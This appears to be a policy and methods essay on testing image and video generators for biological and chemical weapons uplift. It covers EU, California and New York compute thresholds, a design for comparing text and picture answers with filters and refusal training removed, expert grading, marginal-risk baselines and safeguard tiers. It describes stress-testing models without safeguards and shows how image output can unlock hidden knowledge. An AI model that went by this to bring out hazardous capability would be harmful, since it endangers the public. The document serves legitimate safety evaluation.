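OpenAI's published results for its video generators, Sora and Sora 2, include no test of biological risk. For Sora, the company argued that scientific knowledge was outside the tool's scope. But Images 2.0 was an image generator, and an expert found some of its output accurate enough to worry about. That argument now looks weaker for video than it did in 2024, at least for clips that contain legible text or show a procedure.

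OpenAI relies on a monitor and on suspending accounts. A developer that releases a generator's weights can't rely on either, so it needs to know what the generator can draw without these safeguards.

Outside researchers have tested parts of this risk in open-weight generators. Leng and colleagues measured how often seven generators produced harmful pictures, but did not check whether the pictures were scientifically accurate. Zhao and colleagues graded the accuracy of biology diagrams from FLUX.2 [dev] and other generators, but only on harmless textbook subjects. Neither study is a substitute for the expert review that OpenAI carried out on Images 2.0.

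## How to assess an image generator for biological and chemical misuse

OpenAI has used one method to examine its image generator's best pictures and another to measure its average performance. Google DeepMind has tested a language model related to its image generator. A stronger assessment would ask the language model and the image generator the same questions, with one answering in text and the other in pictures, then compare both with what a person could find without either. No developer has published a procedure that does all of this, but most of the parts exist.

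### Which generators the rules cover

The main AI laws don't help much in deciding which image generators to test for weapons risk, because they classify models mostly by the amount of computation used to train them. Regulators measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Most major image generators meet these criteria. The Commission gives the example of a diffusion model with a billion parameters, trained for 200,000 processor-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP. Models that only sharpen pictures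 or fill in missing parts are excluded, however much computation their training took, because their range of tasks is too narrow.

The reasoning behind the criterion is close to the different-risk view. The Commission singles out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it includes image generators because they can make many kinds of picture. Its reasons do not include the possibility that an image generator stores technical knowledge.

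Developers of ordinary general-purpose models have duties covering documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. They must test for severe harms only if a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rate in the Commission's example, a diffusion model would need about 18.5 million processor-hours to reach that threshold. A generator built from a large language model can reach it much more easily, because the Commission also counts the computation used to produce any existing weights that the developer builds in. For example, if a company takes a language model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train it to generate images, the total is 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The generator exceeds the threshold, although the image training accounts for only about 2% of the total.

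Counting computation this way suits the inheritance view except in the case of distillation, where the company instead trains a new generator to imitate a larger model's output. The new generator can inherit knowledge from the larger model, but the company doesn't have to count the computation that trained the larger model.

A company whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, its evidence can include the kinds of input and output the model handles, so a supporter of the different-risk view might make this argument for an image generator. However, the company must prove its case, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. A convincing case would therefore need something like an image-mode test with the filters off. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk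 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

These rules may change. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ threshold as under review. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Enforcement began in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, some about independent evaluations of models. The office didn't name the recipients, so it's unclear whether any request concerned an image generator.

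California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law applies to models trained on broad data and designed for general output, and does not specify a modality. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, which an image could in principle provide.

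President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave more weight to the type of training data. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European criterion also uses 10²³ but excludes models that produce only DNA letters, because they generate neither language nor pictures.

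| Rule | Computation (FLOP) | Treatment of modality |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Model must generate language, or pictures or video from text |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | No further condition |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | None named |
| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequence data | Lower line for sequence data |

None of these lines depends on what a generator can draw, so a more useful rule for developers would be to test any generator that can print a short procedure legibly. They can find out by asking for the white bread recipe and checking the seven numbers. This takes minutes, which answers the different-risk view's objection that weapons testing is wasted effort on a tool for making art. If the numbers are illegible, a company that runs its own generator can stop there and repeat the check with the next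 version. A company that plans to release the weights would still need to do the weapons testing, because somebody else may improve the printing.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer should start with a version of the generator that has no filters and, if possible, no training to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise the test measures the safeguards along with the model's ability. If the model's weights will be public, even this test is too lenient. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge such a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, produced the framework jointly.

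The test needs both short questions from existing biology tests and requests for complete illustrated procedures, which show whether the generator can produce steps that fit together. The developer should also include harmless tasks in the same format, such as recipes and school experiments, to measure how well the generator renders text.

Testers then put each question to the language model, which answers in text, and to the image generator, which answers in pictures. The generator answers each question four times: alone, with a reasoning step, with web search, and with both. Separately, specialists record what a person could find in a fixed time with a search engine, including image search.

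| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Generator alone and language model in text | Knowledge that fails to reach the picture, or that appears only there |
| Generator with and without reasoning | Text knowledge that the finished product can unlock |
| Generator with and without search | Facts that come from the web and not from the weights |
| Finished product and search alone | Whether the picture improves on what anyone could find |
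| Finished product and the best available text model | Whether a chatbot would serve the same person as well |

This design needs its picture half because models can't state everything they can draw, though a supporter of the inheritance view might regard it as redundant. ChatGPT-5 drew film posters far more accurately than it described them, and open models drew jersey numbers that they couldn't state at all. The text half is necessary for interpreting a low score, even though the no-barrier view gives a reason to skip it, since only the picture reaches the user.

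The developer should use a version of the language model that doesn't refuse when testing what knowledge the model contains, but should use the public version of the chatbot, including its refusals, when testing whether the picture adds anything for a user.

### What a low score can hide

A wrong answer in a picture can have three causes. The system may not have the fact, it may have the fact in a form that doesn't reach the picture, or it may try to print the fact and produce a smudge. Let K be the share of questions that the language model answers correctly in text, D the share of those answers that reach the picture, and R the share of those that come out legibly. Some facts may also appear in pictures although the model can't state them, so let V be the share of the remaining questions that the generator answers correctly anyway. The image-mode score is then

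S = K · D · R + (1 − K) · V

Two imaginary generators answer 200 open-ended questions, and both score 25%.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in text (K) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| Known answers that reach the picture (D) | 50% | 100% |
| Legible when they do (R) | 60% | 96% |
| Correct only in the picture | 2 | 0 |
| Image-mode score (S) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
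| Score if every known answer appeared legibly | 162 of 200 (81%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |

If the capability threshold were 50%, both generators would pass. Generator B has little knowledge to reveal, but Generator A has plenty, and ordinary product improvements would bring it out without the model learning any new biology. Raising A's legibility from 60% to 95% would increase its score to about 39%, and adding a reasoning step that also raised D to 90% would increase it to about 70%.

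The developer can measure K directly by asking questions in text. To measure R, it can dictate answers to the generator and count how many it prints correctly, using harmless text of similar length and difficulty. It can then calculate D from the share of known answers that appear legibly. In A's case, 48 of the 160 known answers did, or 30%, and dividing that by an R of 60% gives a D of 50%. This assumes that the generator prints its own answers as accurately as dictated ones. If working out the answer makes the printing worse, the calculated D will be too low because it will include some printing failures.

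Text tests have a milder version of the same problem. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new open-weight language model, reports that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer format, so the scoring program treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring because it wanted to measure knowledge of biology. An image-mode test should likewise correct for smudged text, but it should also report the score for the text as printed, since that is what users get today. The corrected score indicates what the next version could provide if its text is more legible.

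The results should list V separately even when it is small. If A's language model had failed on 40 questions and the generator had drawn correct answers to 20 of them, testing the language model alone would have missed substantial knowledge. Such a result would count heavily against the inheritance view for that generator.

### Expert grading

Experts should grade the answers without knowing which system produced them. Someone who knows that a poster came from an image generator may find errors because they expect them, or may give an attractive layout too much credit. The developer can hide the source by transcribing every picture and mixing the transcripts with the text model's answers and the search results. But transcription removes arrows and drawings, which might add information to the text, so the experts also need to see the original pictures in a separate round after grading the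 transcripts.

At least two experts should grade each answer, and the developer should publish how often they disagreed. The developer can also test the graders by including harmless procedures with known mistakes, such as a bread recipe poster with a baking time of 25 minutes instead of 35. If the experts miss one in five of these mistakes, the developer should trust their "accurate" ratings correspondingly less.

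Scoring a complete procedure requires more than averaging the scores for its steps. Reflection's graders used a rubric of 14 weighted pass-or-fail items, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got before it failed. The specialists who wrote the rubric left out several important items so that the document itself wouldn't help anyone. An image-mode test could use the same approach and also have graders judge whether a novice would have noticed each error.

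The developer should also report the best of several attempts, because a user can keep trying. On one multi-step biology task, Beam averaged 27.9% over single attempts and 51.6% when only the best of three counted. A novice would get less than 51.6%, because they have no expert to pick out the best attempt, but a persistent and knowledgeable user would get more than 27.9%.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

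An accurate picture matters less if anyone can already download a model that gives the same help. Developers of open-weight models therefore often assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gives this comparison more weight than it did in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about a model after publishing it. OpenAI trained its open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable in biology as possible and compared that version with rival models as released. This makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, so a small difference would be reassuring.

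Reflection applied the idea to Beam in November 2026. It compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models and rated it "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons, its term for a model that adds nothing material to the threat. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models and well above SecureBio's expert reference score of 31%. Reflection could still call Beam's contribution immaterial because the next four models scored within a point of it.

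Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but most of Kimi's total came from one person who scored 56. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion because no group worked without a model. At most, it suggests that Beam helps no more than Kimi K3, and ten people per group is too few to be sure of that.

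Assessments of marginal risk can miss a large cumulative increase because the baseline keeps rising. Suppose each new model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, and every developer calls 5% immaterial. After 15 releases, capability has doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), although no developer considered its own increase significant. Newer models are already entering the baseline. In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models then available, and in 2026 Reflection included gpt-oss in its own baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend baseline comparisons but acknowledge that small increases can compound, and they advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

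Defenders of marginal risk are right that, for any single release, withholding a thirteenth model protects nobody if a would-be attacker can already download twelve equivalent ones, and that it deprives researchers and companies of a useful tool. But once the thirteenth is released, nobody can withdraw it, and other developers can cite it to justify their own releases. The argument also depends on the models being equivalent, which a handful of benchmarks can't establish.

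The best solution is to use two baselines. The first is whatever people can get today, which shows what this release changes. The second stays fixed and could be search without AI plus a set of models from a chosen date, which shows the combined effect of all releases since then. California's law already contains something like the second baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't excuse a hazardous answer because a rival's model gives it too.

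Beam's baseline wouldn't transfer directly to an image generator. Reflection used only the 107 text questions in the latest Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out the 172 that need images, and none of its tests required generating an image. The developer of an image generator would have to run open generators such as Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0 on its own tasks. It should also include text models in the comparison, since someone who wants instructions could use text instead of an image.

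### No harmful pictures in 300 attempts

A developer might make 300 pictures, find none that would help an attacker, and conclude that the generator is safe. If the true rate of harmful pictures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

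If none of 300 attempts produces a harmful picture, the upper limit on the rate of harmful pictures is about 1%. A generator with a 1% rate would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful picture in 100 attempts, so 300 clean attempts don't rule out success by a patient user. The developer would need about 3,000 clean attempts to lower the limit to 0.1%. If three of the 300 attempts produced harmful pictures, the upper limit would be about 2.6% by the same kind of calculation.

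The formula requires independent attempts, and test prompts often aren't independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 basic requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 independent attempts than 300, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. The limit also rises if the experts grading the pictures miss harmful ones. If they miss one in five, the limit for 300 independent attempts goes from 1% to about 1.2%.

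The result also holds only for requests like those in the test. A generator could fail on every prompt written by a company's staff but succeed when a specialist knows what to ask for, which is a good reason to have outside experts write some of the test prompts.

### Chemistry needs its own test

Companies often assess biological and chemical weapons under one heading but test mainly biology, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5. Meta's framework has two outcomes in this area: medium-impact biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* assesses an open model against both, using evaluations that focus on biological agents.

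The imbalance is clearest in Reflection's report. For biology, it covers four knowledge tests, two multi-step tasks, a refusal test and the trial with novices. For chemistry, it gives scores only for the 408 WMDP questions, on which Beam got 62.4% and the other models got between 58.6% and 78.2%. Reflection also cites an outside evaluation to support its rating, but gives no chemistry results from it. For an image generator, even the WMDP scores would be missing, because the standard scoring method doesn't work on one.

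Chemistry may be the harder case for developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that most of the language models it tested exceeded its warning threshold for knowledge of chemical hazards, and that their safeguards performed poorly on scenarios based on chemical regulations. If that is still true of newer models, developers can rely on the inheritance argument less often for chemistry.

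Chemists routinely draw molecules, and a drawing with one misplaced bond can show a different substance, which a novice wouldn't notice. Errors are therefore more serious in chemistry, but they are also easier to detect. Software can convert a drawn structure into standard written notation and compare it exactly with the right answer, so the developer can easily measure accuracy on harmless compounds such as caffeine. Experts would still have to judge conditions, quantities and drawings of apparatus, because a correct molecular diagram doesn't tell anyone how to make the substance.

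The statistical limit also has to be calculated separately for biology and chemistry. If a developer makes 200 biology pictures and 100 chemistry pictures and finds nothing harmful, it can't claim the 1% limit for chemistry, because 100 clean attempts are consistent with a harmful rate of up to about 3%.

### Which results should trigger which safeguards

The right response depends on whether the company will run the generator itself or release the weights and give up control over how people use it. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models and sort releases into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which selected security partners tested before Z.AI published the weights.

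The following scheme applies the same idea to image generators. The cut-offs are a proposal, and no company has adopted them.

| Result | If the company runs the generator | If it plans to release the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge in text or pictures | Ordinary content policy | Full release, after a test of further training |
| Knowledge in text, but pictures wrong or illegible | Biological and chemical filters now; new test for each version | Restricted release, since others can improve the printing |
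| Accurate pictures only with search | Filters that also cover search results and rewritten prompts | Test with tools that users could attach, then decide |
| Some accurate pictures, no better than search alone | Filters and monitoring for repeated attempts | Staged release, with outside testing first |
| Accurate pictures that improve on search | Full set of safeguards for a model above the threshold, and outside testing before launch | No release of the weights |

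Supporters of the different-risk view will dislike the second row because it calls for safeguards on a product whose pictures aren't yet accurate. Adding filters takes little extra work for a company that already runs them on its chatbot, as OpenAI does. Generator A in the example could also go from 25% to 70% through improvements that nobody would think of as dangerous, and a company that waited for the pictures to become accurate would add the filter after people had started using the better version.

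Filtering the training data is the one safeguard that still works reasonably well after the model's weights are released, because later users can't recover knowledge the model never learned. They can still train the model on that knowledge, however, and Tse and colleagues note that filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that somebody supplies through search. For an image generator, the filter also has to cover text in the training images.

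The developer should repeat the affected parts of the test whenever it changes the model's training data, design, tools or release method. A new text encoder or a longer reasoning step counts, even if the developer presents it as an improvement in picture quality.

### When a test of the language model is enough

A full assessment is expensive, and for many generators the developer can reasonably infer the result from its language model. If the language model is clearly above the threshold, the developer can protect the image generator to the same standard, and would need to test image mode only if it wanted to relax that protection.

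If the language model is below the threshold, inferring that the generator is too requires stricter conditions. The generator must use that language model, or a weaker related one with similar training data. The tests must have covered both chemistry and biology, without safeguards and with the same search and reasoning tools as the image product. The score should be well below the threshold, to leave a margin for any knowledge added by pictures. The developer also needs evidence that training on pictures didn't teach the generator hazardous facts that the language model lacks. This evidence should come from a search of the training images and a low V on a sample of questions.

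That last condition requires a small amount of image-mode testing. If two experts each spend five minutes on every picture in a set of 300, the grading takes 50 hours of their combined time.
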